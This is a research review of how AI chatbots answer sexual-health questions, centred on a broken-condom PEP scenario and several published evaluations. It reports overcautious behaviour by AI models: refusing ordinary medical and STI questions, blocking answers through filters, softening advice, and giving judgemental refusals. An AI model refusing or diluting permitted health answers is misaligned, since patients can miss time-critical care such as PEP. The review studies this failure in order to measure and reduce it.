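An and colleagues take the opposite view of many of the same prompts. They gave four models that anyone can download 513 prompts, mostly from MinorBench and a similar test called Safe-Child-LLM. They classed 262 of the 2,052 replies as failures, of which 237 were refusals and only 25 were unsafe.

There were 237 refusals and 25 unsafe replies, or about nine refusals for each unsafe reply. This suggests that teenagers are far more likely to be refused an answer than to be shown harmful text, though the ratio depends heavily on how each is defined. Some of the refusals may have been sensible, because the prompts come largely from tests designed to include things a model should refuse. The researchers used Llama Guard to find unsafe replies, and it might not flag one that is unsuitable for a child but not pornographic, so their count could be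 too low.

Refusal rates again varied between models. Qwen2.5-7B refused 18.5% of the prompts and Llama-3.1-8B 17.4%, but gpt-oss-20b refused only 0.4%. By the researchers' measure, gpt-oss-20b still had almost the same share of unsafe replies as Qwen2.5-7B.

The proposed remedy, CR4T, checks each reply and has a model rewrite it if it is unsafe or a refusal. The final reply was safe and not a refusal in 177 of the 262 cases (68%). CR4T succeeded in 25 of 35 cases in the category for sex and personal boundaries. Rewriting every reply worked less well and raised Llama's refusal rate from 17% to 25%.

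The instructions for rewriting replies on sexual subjects require the model to remove explicit sexual descriptions, encourage clear boundaries and recommend a trusted adult where appropriate, but they do not mention tests, clinics or deadlines. A rewritten reply to the boy with the broken condom could therefore be kind and safe, and count as a success, without telling him about PEP. The two models that rated the replies gave them a higher average score for informativeness after rewriting (3.93 out of 5, up from 3.54), but that average covers all subjects.

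### Both mistakes in one product

A badly designed filter can let harmful content through while blocking legitimate questions. For its assessment *Meta AI*, Common Sense Media, a US group that advises parents on technology, tested the chatbot using accounts with teenagers' ages. It found that the chatbot engaged with sexual content, hate speech and eating disorders but refused "legitimate questions about friendships, growing up, or emotional support".

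The filter blocked sexual content much better than before, though it still let some explicit roleplay through. It also missed a description of a teacher grooming a pupil, which did not contain the explicit language that usually triggers filters. Common Sense Media recommended replacing keyword-based filtering with systems that consider context.

The assessment criticises needless refusals but doesn't report how many questions the testers asked or what share Meta AI refused. "Growing up" might include puberty, but STIs are not among the examples. The finding is good evidence that both kinds of failure occurred in the same product, but only weak evidence of how often Meta AI would refuse to help a teenager with an infection.

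In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had added under-18 evaluations to its system cards, the documents that describe a new model's safety tests. The evaluations cover sexual content, among other subjects, and measure how well models meet standards for teenagers in "challenging sensitive-content cases". A high score would be reassuring about sexual roleplay with a 14-year-old, but it would be little evidence that a model answers questions about chlamydia unless the cases included ordinary health questions and the scoring penalised refusals to answer them. The announcement does not mention either. Torney and Radesky, whose institute belongs to Common Sense Media, had not yet been able to test ChatGPT for Teens when it launched, and called for outside testing of its safeguards.

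## What tests of chatbots on sexual-health questions have found

Since 2023, researchers have tested chatbots on sexual-health questions, mostly to check whether the answers are correct. Few counted refusals, so much of the evidence on blocked or vague answers is indirect and comes from the grades the answers received and how the researchers worded their questions.

### Callers' questions in Melbourne

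Nurses at the Melbourne Sexual Health Centre, Australia's largest public sexual-health clinic, answer questions by phone. Between January and April 2024 they wrote down 200 questions from callers, along with the answers they gave. Latt, Aung and colleagues (2025) used five of these questions in a pilot and put the other 195 to three chatbots, all running on GPT-3.5. Two of the chatbots, which the researchers named Alice and Azure after their platforms, had a prompt and documents based on the clinic's website and Australian STI guidelines. The third was ordinary ChatGPT. Three sexual-health physicians graded the replies without knowing which chatbot had written them.

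The nurses had answered 192 of the 195 questions correctly, and the researchers compared the chatbots on those.

| | Alice | Azure | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all 192 questions | 85.2% | 69.3% | 64.8% |
| Correct, 114 general questions | 90.1% | 69.3% | 82.2% |
| Correct, 78 questions about the clinic | 78.2% | 69.2% | 39.3% |
| Acceptably safe, all questions | 96.4% | 97.9% | 94.3% |

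ChatGPT lost most of its marks on matters such as the clinic's opening hours, about which the clinic had given it no information. It answered general sexual-health questions better than the Azure chatbot, which had the clinic's documents.

The Azure chatbot did worse partly because it left 24 of the 192 questions unanswered. Its "restricted configuration" limited it to its prompt and documents, so it told users when these did not cover a question. A content filter on Azure would normally have returned an error instead, and the paper does not report any such errors. But the researchers did not count filter blocks separately, so a few of the 24 questions could have been blocked.

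The published percentages also show how the physicians graded these non-answers. Three physicians rated 192 replies from each chatbot, giving 576 ratings per chatbot. The Azure chatbot's score of 69.3% corresponds to 399 correct ratings. Without the 24 questions, its score was 79.2% of 504 ratings, which is also 399. Every physician must therefore have marked every non-answer as incorrect. The same calculation for safety shows that every physician rated every non-answer as safe, so a study that measured only safety would have given the non-answers full marks.

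Alice's answers to the same 24 questions received 72 ratings, of which 68 (94%) were "correct". Alice had the same prompt and documents but could also use whatever else GPT-3.5 had learned. The restriction therefore kept the Azure chatbot from giving answers that the underlying model could probably have given.

The study cannot show how the chatbots respond to patients' own words, because they received only the nurses' summaries, which had a median length of 14 words. If a caller said "I bottomed", the nurse may have written "receptive anal sex".

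### Answers to politely worded questions

Two early tests are now mainly of historical interest. In one, described in Medical Xpress' *ChatGPT could help reduce vaccine hesitancy and provide helpful advice on STIs* (2024), doctors in Singapore asked ChatGPT 17 common questions about STIs. Two infectious-disease experts compared the replies with the CDC's 2021 guidelines and found them mostly accurate. Asked how to prevent STIs, ChatGPT recommended safer sex, vaccination against HPV (human papillomavirus) and abstinence, but left out PrEP. It offered a choice of two antibiotics for chlamydia, although the CDC prefers one, and did not emphasise testing for other STIs.

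Matthew Koh, who led the research, said that the advice "lacked specificity" and did not account for a person's own risk. The advice resembles a softened answer, but avoidance of sexual words is unlikely to explain why it omitted PrEP, since the name of a medicine is not sexual vocabulary. The model may have just produced a general list. Medical Xpress does not mention refusals or which version of ChatGPT the doctors used.

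*Assessing ChatGPT's Potential in HIV Prevention Communication* (De Vito, Colpani and colleagues, 2024) reports the other early test, which took place in June 2023, the year of Egli's complaint. Three junior doctors wrote 130 questions about HIV and put them to GPT-4. Fifty-four were about behaviour that increases the risk of HIV, and 36 were about preventive medicine. HIV specialists and members of HIV community organisations graded the answers, and three experts in gender and queer studies graded the language.

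GPT-4's answers had a median accuracy score of 5.5 out of 6. Graders also scored completeness from 1 to 3, and no answer got a 1, the score for answers with significant parts missing. A refusal would surely have scored 1, so GPT-4 probably answered all 130 questions. It advised seeing a health professional in only 51 answers. De Vito and colleagues considered this too few, but it shows that the model was not routinely sending people to a doctor instead of answering.

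GPT-4 also used the words "top" and "bottom" when writing about anal sex. The language experts objected because these words come mainly from gay men and might suggest that only gay men have anal sex. This objection is about inclusion and is nearly the opposite of a complaint about censorship. The researchers had worded almost all their questions neutrally, so they could not tell how GPT-4 would respond to cruder language.

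In *AI Chatbots as Sources of STD Information*, Yıldız and Söğütdelen (2025) entered 11 popular searches from Google Trends, such as "herpes", "chlamydia" and "gay sexually transmitted diseases symptoms", into ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 1.5, Perplexity and Microsoft's Copilot. Two urologists graded the replies with several scales for health information. On DISCERN, which rates the quality of written information about treatment, Perplexity and Copilot each averaged 42, Gemini 38 and ChatGPT 33. Yıldız and Söğütdelen call the two higher scores good, but the bands in their methods section class 39 to 50 as fair.

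These scores are a poor measure of vagueness. The scales give higher scores to text that names its sources, and the paper attributes much of the difference between the chatbots to that. A one-word search also describes no personal situation, so a general reply is reasonable. The paper does not report whether any chatbot refused to answer.

By the summer of 2026, models scored near the top of the grading scales. When Zhang and colleagues put their 30 questions to three models in July, the least accurate, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, still had a median accuracy score of 4.88 out of 5. All three had a median of 5 for safety and at least 4.75 for completeness. Some questions covered subjects that a cautious model might avoid, such as whether teenagers can get tested without their parents knowing and what extra screening men who have sex with men need.

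Zhang and colleagues did not report refusals as an outcome. The high medians rule out frequent refusals, but there could have been a few. The researchers also made answers more likely by adding a system prompt to every question that described the model as "a helpful medical information assistant". They left out questions that depended on an individual's circumstances, which also made answers more likely and would have excluded the question from the man with the broken condom.

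An answer can also be too hard to read. By a standard formula, the median GPT-5.4 reply required 16 years of schooling, compared with about 12 for the other two models and the 6 recommended for patients. A quarter of GPT-5.4's replies scored above 25 years, which suggests that the formula counted bulleted lists without full stops as very long sentences and so probably overstates the difficulty. The two specialists found GPT-5.4 easier to understand than DeepSeek, but they are doctors, and no patients took part.

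### A gay man's questions after prostate cancer

The best evidence that chatbots will discuss gay sex explicitly comes from a small qualitative study, *Generative AI Chatbots as Digital Adjuncts for Sexual Health Information* (Christiansen, Eriksson and Fagerström, 2026). In February and March 2025, the first author, a gay man and specialist nurse, played a patient in conversations with ChatGPT (GPT-4o), Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Copilot and Gemini 2.0 Flash. He told each chatbot that he was a 53-year-old gay man with prostate cancer and worried about his sex life after treatment. He then asked whether there was anything specific he should consider as a gay man.

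All four chatbots explicitly described how treatment might affect sex between men. Claude said that receptive anal sex could generally resume after healing, usually four to six weeks after surgery, and that erection problems might affect insertive anal sex more than other kinds of sex. It added that some men change their preferred role. ChatGPT mentioned "hookup culture" and recommended lubrication and fantasy. All four used inclusive language and did not assume that the patient's partner was a woman.

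According to the paper's methods section, the second question explicitly mentioned anal sex and the insertive and receptive roles, but the question as printed mentions neither. The chatbots seem to have raised these subjects themselves, which makes the result more impressive, because a model trained to avoid the word "anal" could easily have written about intimacy and communication instead. The replies also reached the user, so no filter blocked them.

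This is strong evidence against the general claim that models censor sexual vocabulary, but it doesn't show that they never do. The author held one conversation with each chatbot, and he gave a cancer diagnosis in his first sentence, which made the medical purpose obvious. His messages contained no sexual term stronger than "sex life", so they hardly tested the filters on incoming messages.

Christiansen and colleagues did not set out to grade medical accuracy. They noticed no invented facts, but when listing support groups, one chatbot confused Swedish Hospital, a US health service, with hospitals in Sweden.

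### Questions in Nepali

All these tests were in English. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Responses to Sexual and Reproductive Health Queries* (Sharma, Khadka and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test in another language. Between October 2023 and February 2024, field workers across Nepal recruited 9,035 people, including students, mothers' groups and community health volunteers, to chat with GPT-3.5. Some used the plain model, and others used a version that first looked up passages in Nepali health booklets. Four experts in sexual and reproductive health graded the replies to 14,132 questions.

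They judged 62.1% of the replies accurate, although the paper's discussion gives 58.8%. Only 35.1% were "proper", meaning accurate, complete, relevant, in the user's language and free of several other faults. The paper also reports that 74.0% of all replies were inadequate because they left out something important. These last two figures cannot both apply to all the replies, because an inadequate reply cannot be proper and they add up to 109%. The 74.0% may refer only to replies with some fault. Many replies without errors were still incomplete, which matters for a patient who needs the missing detail.

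GPT-3.5's weak Nepali seems to be a better explanation than avoidance of sexual subjects. About 84% of the questions were in Nepali, but only 73.5% of the replies were, and some replies mixed Nepali with English or Hindi. Sex was the second most common topic, after menstruation, and received the most proper replies.

Many users typed Nepali in the Latin alphabet, as people often do on phones. When Sharma and colleagues put 100 of the questions to GPT-4, accuracy rose from 26% to 50%, but 21 replies were inaccurate. In 17 of those, the question was in Latin letters and GPT-4 replied in Latin letters too. It did better when it answered such questions in Devanagari, the usual script for Nepali. Everyday spelling can therefore make an answer less accurate even without a filter or refusal, and everyday sexual slang might do the same.

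The experts had no label for refusals, so they would presumably have marked them as inadequate, along with replies that were merely too short. The conversations the researchers selected contained 27,689 messages but only 24,545 responses, so about 11% of messages went unanswered. Filters, technical faults or users closing the page could all have contributed, and the totals do not distinguish between them.

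The grading may also have discouraged frank language, because it counted obscene words in a reply as a safety fault, under sensitivity. Experts found only 51 insensitive or offensive replies, but a model could lose marks for repeating a user's own slang to check that it had understood. Users probably also wrote less freely than they would have at home, because they chatted in group workshops, where the researchers admit that people may have looked at each other's screens.

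### Myna Bolo and HealthBench

A low grade can also come from a grading scheme that does not suit the users. OpenAI's HealthBench tests how models handle 5,000 health conversations. Doctors wrote a list of criteria for each conversation, with each criterion worth between −10 and +10 points, and another model checks the reply against the list.

In *Beyond the Rubric*, S. Dey and colleagues (2025) used HealthBench to test Myna Bolo, a WhatsApp chatbot that an Indian women's health charity built for women in a poor part of Mumbai. They found 637 conversations about sexual and reproductive health in HealthBench and used the 330 that consisted of a single question. Myna Bolo answered 244 of these, and the automatic grader consistently gave its answers low scores. But two reviewers who knew the local setting, one with a background in public health and one with training in reproductive health, judged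 many of the answers accurate and suitable.

Some of HealthBench's criteria assumed that the user was American. When a woman asked how much a contraceptive coil costs, Myna Bolo told her that government hospitals in India fit it for free. The grader marked the answer down for not discussing US insurance. When another woman asked which fish were safe in pregnancy, Myna Bolo lost marks for recommending fish sold in India and not listing the high-mercury species to avoid.

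One disagreement was about sexual wording. A user whose period was almost two weeks late asked whether this was normal. Myna Bolo listed pregnancy among the possible causes and wrote, "If there's a chance, think about taking a test." Under HealthBench's criteria, the answer should have explicitly recommended a test if the user was sexually active. Dey and colleagues defend the softer phrase because it does not presume that an unmarried woman has had sex, a sensitive matter in India.

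The researchers regard the two phrases as equivalent in practice, and they are for a woman who knows how pregnancy happens. But the researchers also describe poor sex education as a barrier to care, and a girl who has had little sex education may not know whether there is "a chance". Indirect language works only if the user can understand what is left unsaid. A chatbot could avoid both problems by explaining which kinds of sex can lead to pregnancy, without asking whether she has had any.

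Myna Bolo told users that it could not respond to the other 86 questions, or 26.1%. The researchers say this was mainly because some questions mentioned places that its documents did not cover, such as Egypt or Germany, and others needed expert knowledge, such as diagnostic codes. Neither reason has to do with sexual words. As in Melbourne, a chatbot that relied on a limited set of documents left many questions unanswered, and someone who only counted the non-answers could have mistaken this for a refusal to discuss sex.

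In one example concerning HIV, Myna Bolo recommended a doctor's appointment when asked for the official CDC guidelines on PEP after a needlestick injury. The researchers reply that the question was in professional language and that the chatbot is for ordinary women. This describes the design fairly, but a cleaner pricked by a discarded needle has the same 72-hour limit for starting PEP as a nurse.

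The local reviewers also co-wrote the paper, and the charity that built the chatbot was a research partner. Their examples are convincing because readers can check them against the criteria. The paper does not report how many of the 244 answers the reviewers considered good, so it shows that HealthBench can score a local chatbot unfairly but not how often this happens.

### Refusals in other areas of medicine

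Some recent models refuse many medical questions. Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 eight sets of medical and biological questions and counted refusals separately from wrong answers. Fable 5 came out in June 2026, and Anthropic has since released newer versions. The table shows where Fable 5 refused.

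| Test | Content | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| RareBench | Diagnosing rare diseases | 1,115 of 1,122 (99.4%) |
| PathVQA | Images of diseased tissue | 71 of 171 (41.5%) |
| PubMedQA | Questions on research summaries | 200 of 1,000 (20.0%) |
| MedQA | US medical licensing exam | 222 of 1,273 (17.4%) |
| MedXpertQA, text | Specialist exams | 305 of 2,450 (12.4%) |
| MedXpertQA, images | Specialist exams with images | 32 of 400 (8.0%) |

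The paper's results list 1,945 refusals, all on these six of the eight tests, although its discussion mentions refusals on five. On the four text tests, GPT-5 and two older Claude models refused at most 0.4% of the questions.

On the licensing exam, Fable 5 missed 258 questions, mostly because it refused to answer. The three other models all answered 215 of those correctly, so difficulty doesn't explain the refusals. When Fable 5 did answer, it was at least as accurate as the others. On RareBench, it still refused about 91% of the questions it had refused before when the prompt was made less formal.

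Many of these refusals appear to come from a filter. Of the 305 refusals on the specialist text exam, 266 contained no text. The other 39 contained substantial medical reasoning, but the system still marked them as refused. Anthropic describes a safeguard in Fable 5 that is meant to block help with dangerous biology and chemistry, such as designing viruses. Okonkwo and colleagues could not tell from outside whether this safeguard caused the refusals, but if it did, it also blocked answers to many ordinary medical questions.

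The researchers give no separate figure for sexual health. The refused questions they describe are about subjects such as inherited metabolic disease, antibodies and the electrical activity of the heart. On the licensing exam, 92.3% of refusals were in the basic-science part. Refusals of this kind could still affect sexual-health counselling, because patients also ask about mechanisms. "How does HIV get through the lining of the rectum?" is about how a virus infects tissue. A filter for dangerous biology might block it even if a filter for sexual content let it through, and changing the sexual-content threshold would then make no difference.

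Refusals were much rarer in conversations that resemble everyday use. In *HealthBench-Psych*, Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) ran 20 models on 610 mental-health conversations selected from HealthBench. Claude Opus 5 refused ten, Claude Fable 5 refused three, and the other 18 models refused none.

The ten refusals by Opus 5 mostly concerned psychiatric medicines and requests from clinicians about their patients. The three by Fable 5 were about Alzheimer's disease and related subjects. None of the topics the researchers name is sexual, but they chose conversations about mental health, so few could have been about STIs. They also counted only empty replies that the company's system had labelled as refusals. A written refusal such as "I'm sorry, I can't discuss that" would have received a low grade but would not have been among the 13.

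Flathers and colleagues point out that a company that has already run all of HealthBench can pick out the results for one specialty without rerunning the test. It could therefore count how often its model refused in the 637 conversations on sexual and reproductive health that Dey and colleagues identified.

### What the wording of the questions leaves untested

The table shows how each sexual-health study worded its questions and what it found out about missing answers.

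| Study | Wording | Questions left unanswered |
|---|---|---|
| Latt and colleagues | Nurses' summaries of phone calls | 24 of 192, because of a limit on sources |
| Medical Xpress | Common questions, chosen by doctors | Not reported |
| De Vito and colleagues | Neutral questions, written by doctors | None, judging by the grades |
| Yıldız and Söğütdelen | Popular search terms | Not reported |
| Christiansen and colleagues | Two polite questions per chatbot | None |
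| Sharma and colleagues | Users' own words, in workshops | Refusals not labelled |
| Dey and colleagues | Single questions from HealthBench | 86 of 330, mostly outside the chatbot's scope |
| Zhang and colleagues | Grammatical questions, chosen by researchers | Not reported |

Only the Nepali study graded large numbers of questions in users' own words, and its labels do not separate refusals from other incomplete answers. In most of the other studies, a professional chose or rewrote the questions before the chatbot received them. This makes grading easier because the meaning of each question is clear, but it also removes the words most likely to trigger a filter or a learned refusal. A model could answer "How effective are condoms at preventing STIs?" perfectly and refuse to help a man who describes in crude terms how his condom broke.

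Small tests can also miss refusals by chance. If a model refuses a share *p* of questions, the probability that it refuses none of *n* independent questions is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 30 questions, this probability falls below 5% only when *p* is above about 10%, so a model that answers all 30 could still have a refusal rate of nearly one in ten. The threshold is about 2.3% for De Vito's 130 questions, and a tester would need about 300 questions to lower it to 1%. These thresholds apply only to questions worded like those in the test.

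### A paired test of vocabulary

To find out whether the words themselves matter, a researcher could ask the same question in different vocabulary and compare the answers. *IatroBench* used a similar principle when it put matching questions to models as a physician and as a layperson. For sexual health, the person and the situation would stay the same, and only the sexual terms would change:

| Vocabulary | Question |
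|---|---|
| Clinical | I had receptive anal intercourse last night and the condom broke. What should I do? |
| Plain | A man put his penis in my anus last night and the condom broke. What should I do? |
| Slang | A guy did me up the butt last night and the condom broke. What should I do? |
| Community | I bottomed last night and the condom broke. What should I do? |

All four versions give a counsellor the same facts. If the slang version said only "butt sex", it would leave out the user's role, which might justify a vaguer answer. People who use these words should write the slang and community versions, and clinicians should confirm that each version calls for the same advice.

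With callers' consent, a clinic like Melbourne's could keep their exact words alongside the nurse's summary and put both versions to the chatbot. Comparing the answers would show how much the nurse's rewriting helps, although the versions would differ in more than vocabulary because spoken questions ramble.

The researcher would send each version several times, each time in a new conversation, because a single reply is unreliable. Zhang and colleagues asked every question twice and found only modest consistency between the two sets of grades. The researcher would then classify each reply as blocked, refused, softened or complete, using saved error codes to distinguish blocks from refusals and a checklist of required content to distinguish softened replies from complete ones.

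Clinicians would write the checklist before seeing any replies. For the question about a broken condom, it might include the 72-hour limit for PEP and the later rectal swab. Graders would see the clinical version of the question beside every reply, whichever version the chatbot had received, so that crude wording could not influence them.

Suppose a researcher tests 200 questions in a clinical and a slang version, and counts blocked, refused and softened replies as failures. These invented results show how the comparison works:

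| | Slang version complete | Slang version failed |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical version complete | 179 | 14 |
| Clinical version failed | 3 | 4 |

The chatbot fails on 7 clinical questions (3.5%) and 18 slang questions (9%), a difference of 5.5 percentage points. It answered both versions of 179 questions and failed both versions of 4, so those pairs can't be used to tell whether wording matters. In the other 17 pairs, it failed only the slang version 14 times and only the clinical version 3 times. If wording made no difference, either version would be equally likely to be the one that failed, and the chance of a split at least this uneven would be about 1.3%. The researcher could therefore be fairly confident that the slang made the answers worse.

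But the chatbot may have trouble with slang in general, as GPT-4 did with Nepali in Latin letters. To check, the researcher would add pairs unrelated to sex, such as "I've been vomiting since last night" and "I've been puking since last night". If slang raised failures by 2 points on these pairs and by 5.5 points on the sexual questions, about 3.5 points would be specific to sexual slang. The test also needs some requests for pornography that use the same slang, because otherwise a chatbot that answered everything would get a perfect score.

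The same questions can help find the cause of the failures. The researcher could run them through the company's app and through the developer interface, with and without a system prompt that introduces a sexual-health service. If the failures carry a filter's error code, the clinic can try a different threshold. If the model declines in its own words but answers once the system prompt is added, the clinic can fix the problem itself. If the model softens its answers to slang in every setting, that would point to its training, and the clinic might do better with another model.

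Some pairs should be short conversations in which the sexual detail comes in the second or third message, with "He came inside me" in one and "He ejaculated inside me" in the other. Single questions would not show whether a filter ignores earlier messages.

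## What a blocked or vague answer costs the patient

The harm from a blocked or vague answer depends on what the patient needed to know and how soon. When a condom breaks during receptive anal sex, one part of the answer is urgent and most of the rest can wait. Suppose this happens to a man at 11 p.m. on a Saturday and he asks a chatbot about it two hours later.

### What he needs to know

Current US guidance on PEP, *Antiretroviral Postexposure Prophylaxis After Sexual, Injection Drug Use, or Other Nonoccupational Exposure* (Tanner, O'Shea and colleagues, 2025), calls exposure to HIV a medical emergency. The man should take the first dose as soon as possible, ideally within 24 hours of the exposure (by 11 p.m. on Sunday) and no later than 72 hours after it (11 p.m. on Tuesday). If he waits for his local clinic to open at 9 a.m. on Monday, 34 hours will have passed, so a good answer sends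 him to an emergency department now. NHS Scotland's *PEP for HIV*, written for patients who come to emergency departments, includes failed condoms among the few sexual exposures that call for PEP.

The decision also depends on the other man's HIV status and treatment. PEP is recommended if he has HIV and his treatment is not known to be suppressing the virus. If his HIV status is unknown, a clinician has to judge the individual case. A chatbot can ask what the patient knows about his partner's status and treatment, and whether the patient already takes PrEP and has missed doses, but it should not make him find out his partner's status before he seeks care. Tanner and colleagues tell clinicians not to delay PEP while they investigate the partner's status, because the patient can stop taking it if the partner is found not to have HIV.

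The rest of his care follows a timetable:

| When | What happens |
|---|---|
| First visit | First dose of PEP, without waiting for laboratory results; HIV, syphilis, hepatitis B, kidney and liver tests; a rectal swab for gonorrhoea and chlamydia, and a throat swab if he also gave oral sex |
| Within 24 hours of the visit | The clinic checks that he has the medicine and can tolerate it |
| 1 to 2 weeks after exposure | Repeat swabs, if the first were negative and he had no treatment for these infections |
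| 4 to 6 weeks | HIV test, and a syphilis test if the partner might have had it |
| 12 weeks | Final HIV test, and another syphilis test if needed |

A patient's first HIV test after a possible exposure shows only whether he already had the virus. He takes post-exposure prophylaxis (PEP) for 28 days, and one preferred treatment is a single tablet a day. He can also ask about doxy-PEP, one dose of the antibiotic doxycycline taken within 72 hours of sex, which clinicians may consider for men who have sex with men.

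If he expects to be exposed again, he can move straight from PEP to PrEP. The CDC recommends a choice of two kinds of tablet, cabotegravir injections or, since September 2025, a lenacapavir injection every six months (Abene, 2025, *CDC Adds Twice-Yearly Lenacapavir to HIV PrEP Options*).

A chatbot does not have to put all this in its first reply. It could begin: "Go to an emergency department now and ask for PEP, medicine that can prevent HIV. It works best if you start today, and you must start within 72 hours." It can explain the swabs and PrEP in the next message, or in the morning.

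### What he can do after each reply

The table compares that answer with three kinds of failure.

| Reply | What he knows afterwards | What he can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Full answer | PEP exists, he has to hurry, and an emergency department may have it | Go tonight, ask for PEP by name, and later ask for a rectal swab |
| Softened answer: "Consider getting tested and speak to a healthcare provider" | He should see someone at some point | Ring a clinic on Monday, and start PEP in time if the clinic sees him quickly |
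| Refusal with a referral: "I can't help with this. Please contact a sexual-health clinic" | Who can help, but not how soon he must go | Look for a clinic or a night helpline |
| Bare error message | Only that he has no answer | Reword the question, try another chatbot or search the web |

By this comparison, the softened answer could do more harm than the error message. A man who sees an error knows he still needs an answer, and a web search for "condom broke HIV" may lead him to information about PEP within minutes, whereas he may go to bed without searching if he has read three sensible paragraphs about testing. If he then rings on Monday and accepts an appointment for Wednesday at 9 a.m., he will arrive 82 hours after the condom broke, past the 72-hour limit for starting PEP.

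A refusal with a good referral could be better than a softened answer. "I can't discuss this, but an emergency department can give you medicine to prevent HIV if you go tonight" doesn't mention sex but still gives the patient the most important information. The referral has to be correct, though. One chatbot that Christiansen and colleagues tested mistook a US hospital group for hospitals in Sweden, which would be a serious mistake for a patient who needs care that night.

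These comparisons are inferences from what each reply contains, because none of the chatbot tests followed patients to see what they did next. The safety ratings that Latt and colleagues collected don't measure the effect on patients either. A reply that doesn't answer the question can be rated safe if it contains no bad advice, regardless of what happens to the patient who needed an answer.

### Lost hours

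A man who has never heard of PEP doesn't know that he needs to seek care within 72 hours. Tanner and colleagues describe knowing that PEP exists, and seeking care within that time, as the first step in using it.

The evidence that delay matters comes largely from studies of monkeys. In one experiment, researchers exposed rhesus monkeys rectally to SIV, a relative of HIV, and started treatment after different delays. Six months after exposure, they stopped treatment and monitored the monkeys for the virus's return.

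| Treatment began after | Monkeys in which the virus returned |
|---|---|
| 6 hours | 0 of 5 |
| 1 day | 1 of 5 |
| 2 days | 3 of 5 |
| 3 days | 5 of 5 |

Results for late treatment were more encouraging in a second experiment, which exposed macaques vaginally to HIV-2. None of the animals that started treatment after 12 or 36 hours became infected, and only one of three did after 72 hours, compared with three of four that had no treatment. Both experiments used very small groups, and the second used a different virus and medicine from those in the man's case. Nobody has run a placebo-controlled trial of PEP in people, and no human data define a different deadline. But both experiments suggest that protection weakens before 72 hours, so a reply that gives him only the final deadline could still leave him less protected if he waits.

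Most men who miss PEP will not get HIV. Even with a partner who has untreated HIV, the risk from one act of receptive anal sex without a condom is about 1.4%. But those who are infected will have HIV for life, because treatment suppresses the virus without curing it.

The claim that delayed care harms patients is therefore reasonably well supported. A chatbot's refusal could plausibly cause such a delay, but this is untested.

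### Correct answers to the wrong question

A patient can only ask about what he knows. The man with the broken condom may ask, "When should I get an HIV test?" because he has only heard of testing. "Wait a few weeks, because a test can't detect a recent infection" would be accurate, but he would miss the deadline for PEP while he waited. A counsellor would notice that the condom broke two hours ago and tell him about PEP.

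A chatbot can do the same only if it has the details. If the patient writes only "the condom broke last night", the reply may focus on emergency contraception. If a softened answer replaces "receptive anal sex" with "unprotected sex", he may look up the risk of vaginal sex, which is many times lower. These misunderstandings are inferred, but the figures that make them dangerous are well established.

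Leaving out the test site is a similar problem, because a urine test alone can miss a rectal infection. If the chatbot never mentions a rectal swab, a clinician who takes a full history can correct the omission, but a man who orders a urine kit online has nobody to correct it and may take a negative result as proof that he is well. An explicit answer could also mention that patients can usually take the swab themselves, and a man who dreads the examination might go to the clinic if he knew this. According to the CDC, studies have found self-collected throat and rectal swabs acceptable.

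### Refusals that pass judgement

The wording of a refusal may matter as well as the missing information. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, classified the way 16 models declined requests. They sent each model 200 prompts that Llama Guard's categories marked as unsafe, such as a request for instructions on paralysing someone with a knife. Models declined in 77% of cases, and a filter blocked another 2% with an error. The researchers sorted the models' own refusals by the reason given:

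| Reason | Share of refusals | How it might sound to the man with the broken condom (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics | 70% | "That would be inappropriate and potentially harmful" |
| None | 23% | "I can't help with that" |
| Company policy | 6% | "My guidelines don't let me discuss this" |
| Lack of ability | 1% | "I don't have access to medical information" |

A refusal that cites policy attributes the limit to the company, while one that cites ethics implies that the user's request was wrong. That criticism may be deserved when someone wants to paralyse a stranger, but when a model has misread a health question, the patient hears that the sex he had was somehow improper.

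Claude Opus 4.6 gave an ethical reason in 92% of its refusals, while GPT-4o gave no reason in 92% of its refusals. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models from early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of refusals, but by early 2026 the rate had fallen to between 0% and 4%. Kim and Kim found that removing the apology from training examples reduced needless refusals, so its disappearance may be good for patients overall, although the remaining refusals may sound harsher.

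Some replies that the researchers coded as sympathetic were also judgemental. When asked for chat groups that share child abuse images, Claude Opus 4.6 declined and suggested a helpline for people attracted to children. That was a sensible reply. But Llama 3.1-405B once linked a harmless statement about married couples to the abuse of minors, and a patient given the helpline's number after a similar mistake might never ask again.

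Li and colleagues cite earlier research in which users found brief denials more frustrating and less useful than replies that offered information or another direction. They also cite work suggesting that abrupt refusals in sensitive conversations may cause shame. Li and colleagues did not measure users' reactions themselves. Their percentages cover refusals of mostly harmful requests, so they do not show how models word the rarer refusal of an ordinary STI question. The closest category is specialised advice, which can include medical advice under Llama Guard's definition. The models declined only 47% of the prompts in that category.

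The link between shame and missed care is better supported. Tanner and colleagues list stigma and shame among the barriers to getting PEP, and advise clinicians to use clear, direct language that does not shame the patient.

Models that answer can still differ in tone. The specialists who graded replies for Zhang and colleagues also scored how respectful and non-judgemental the language was, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6 scored higher than GPT-5.4. The researchers describe the scale as exploratory, so it is uncertain whether the man with the broken condom would notice the difference.

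### Why he asked a chatbot first

Advice to see a doctor sends some people back to the conversation they were trying to avoid. Patients with stigmatised conditions such as HIV may hesitate to seek treatment, and may withhold information or lie when they do, according to research cited in *Investigating Whether AI Will Replace Human Physicians*. *Access without speakability*, a study of men who have sex with men in China, describes sexual healthcare as a setting where patients judge how much of their sexual lives they can safely reveal.

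The questions that determine which swabs a patient needs can be embarrassing. *Chatbot-assisted self-assessment (CASA)* reports interviews with 41 people, most of them from ethnic minorities. One remembered staff asking about oral and anal sex at a first clinic visit, and thought such questions might be easier to answer with a chatbot than face to face. Another expected people to feel less shame because "they're talking to a robot".

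The review *Chatbots to Improve Sexual and Reproductive Health* found that people value chatbots as anonymous and non-judgemental, especially where sexual health carries a stigma. However, the evidence that people disclose more to a chatbot than to a person comes mainly from mental health care. Anonymity also depends on having a private phone or computer.

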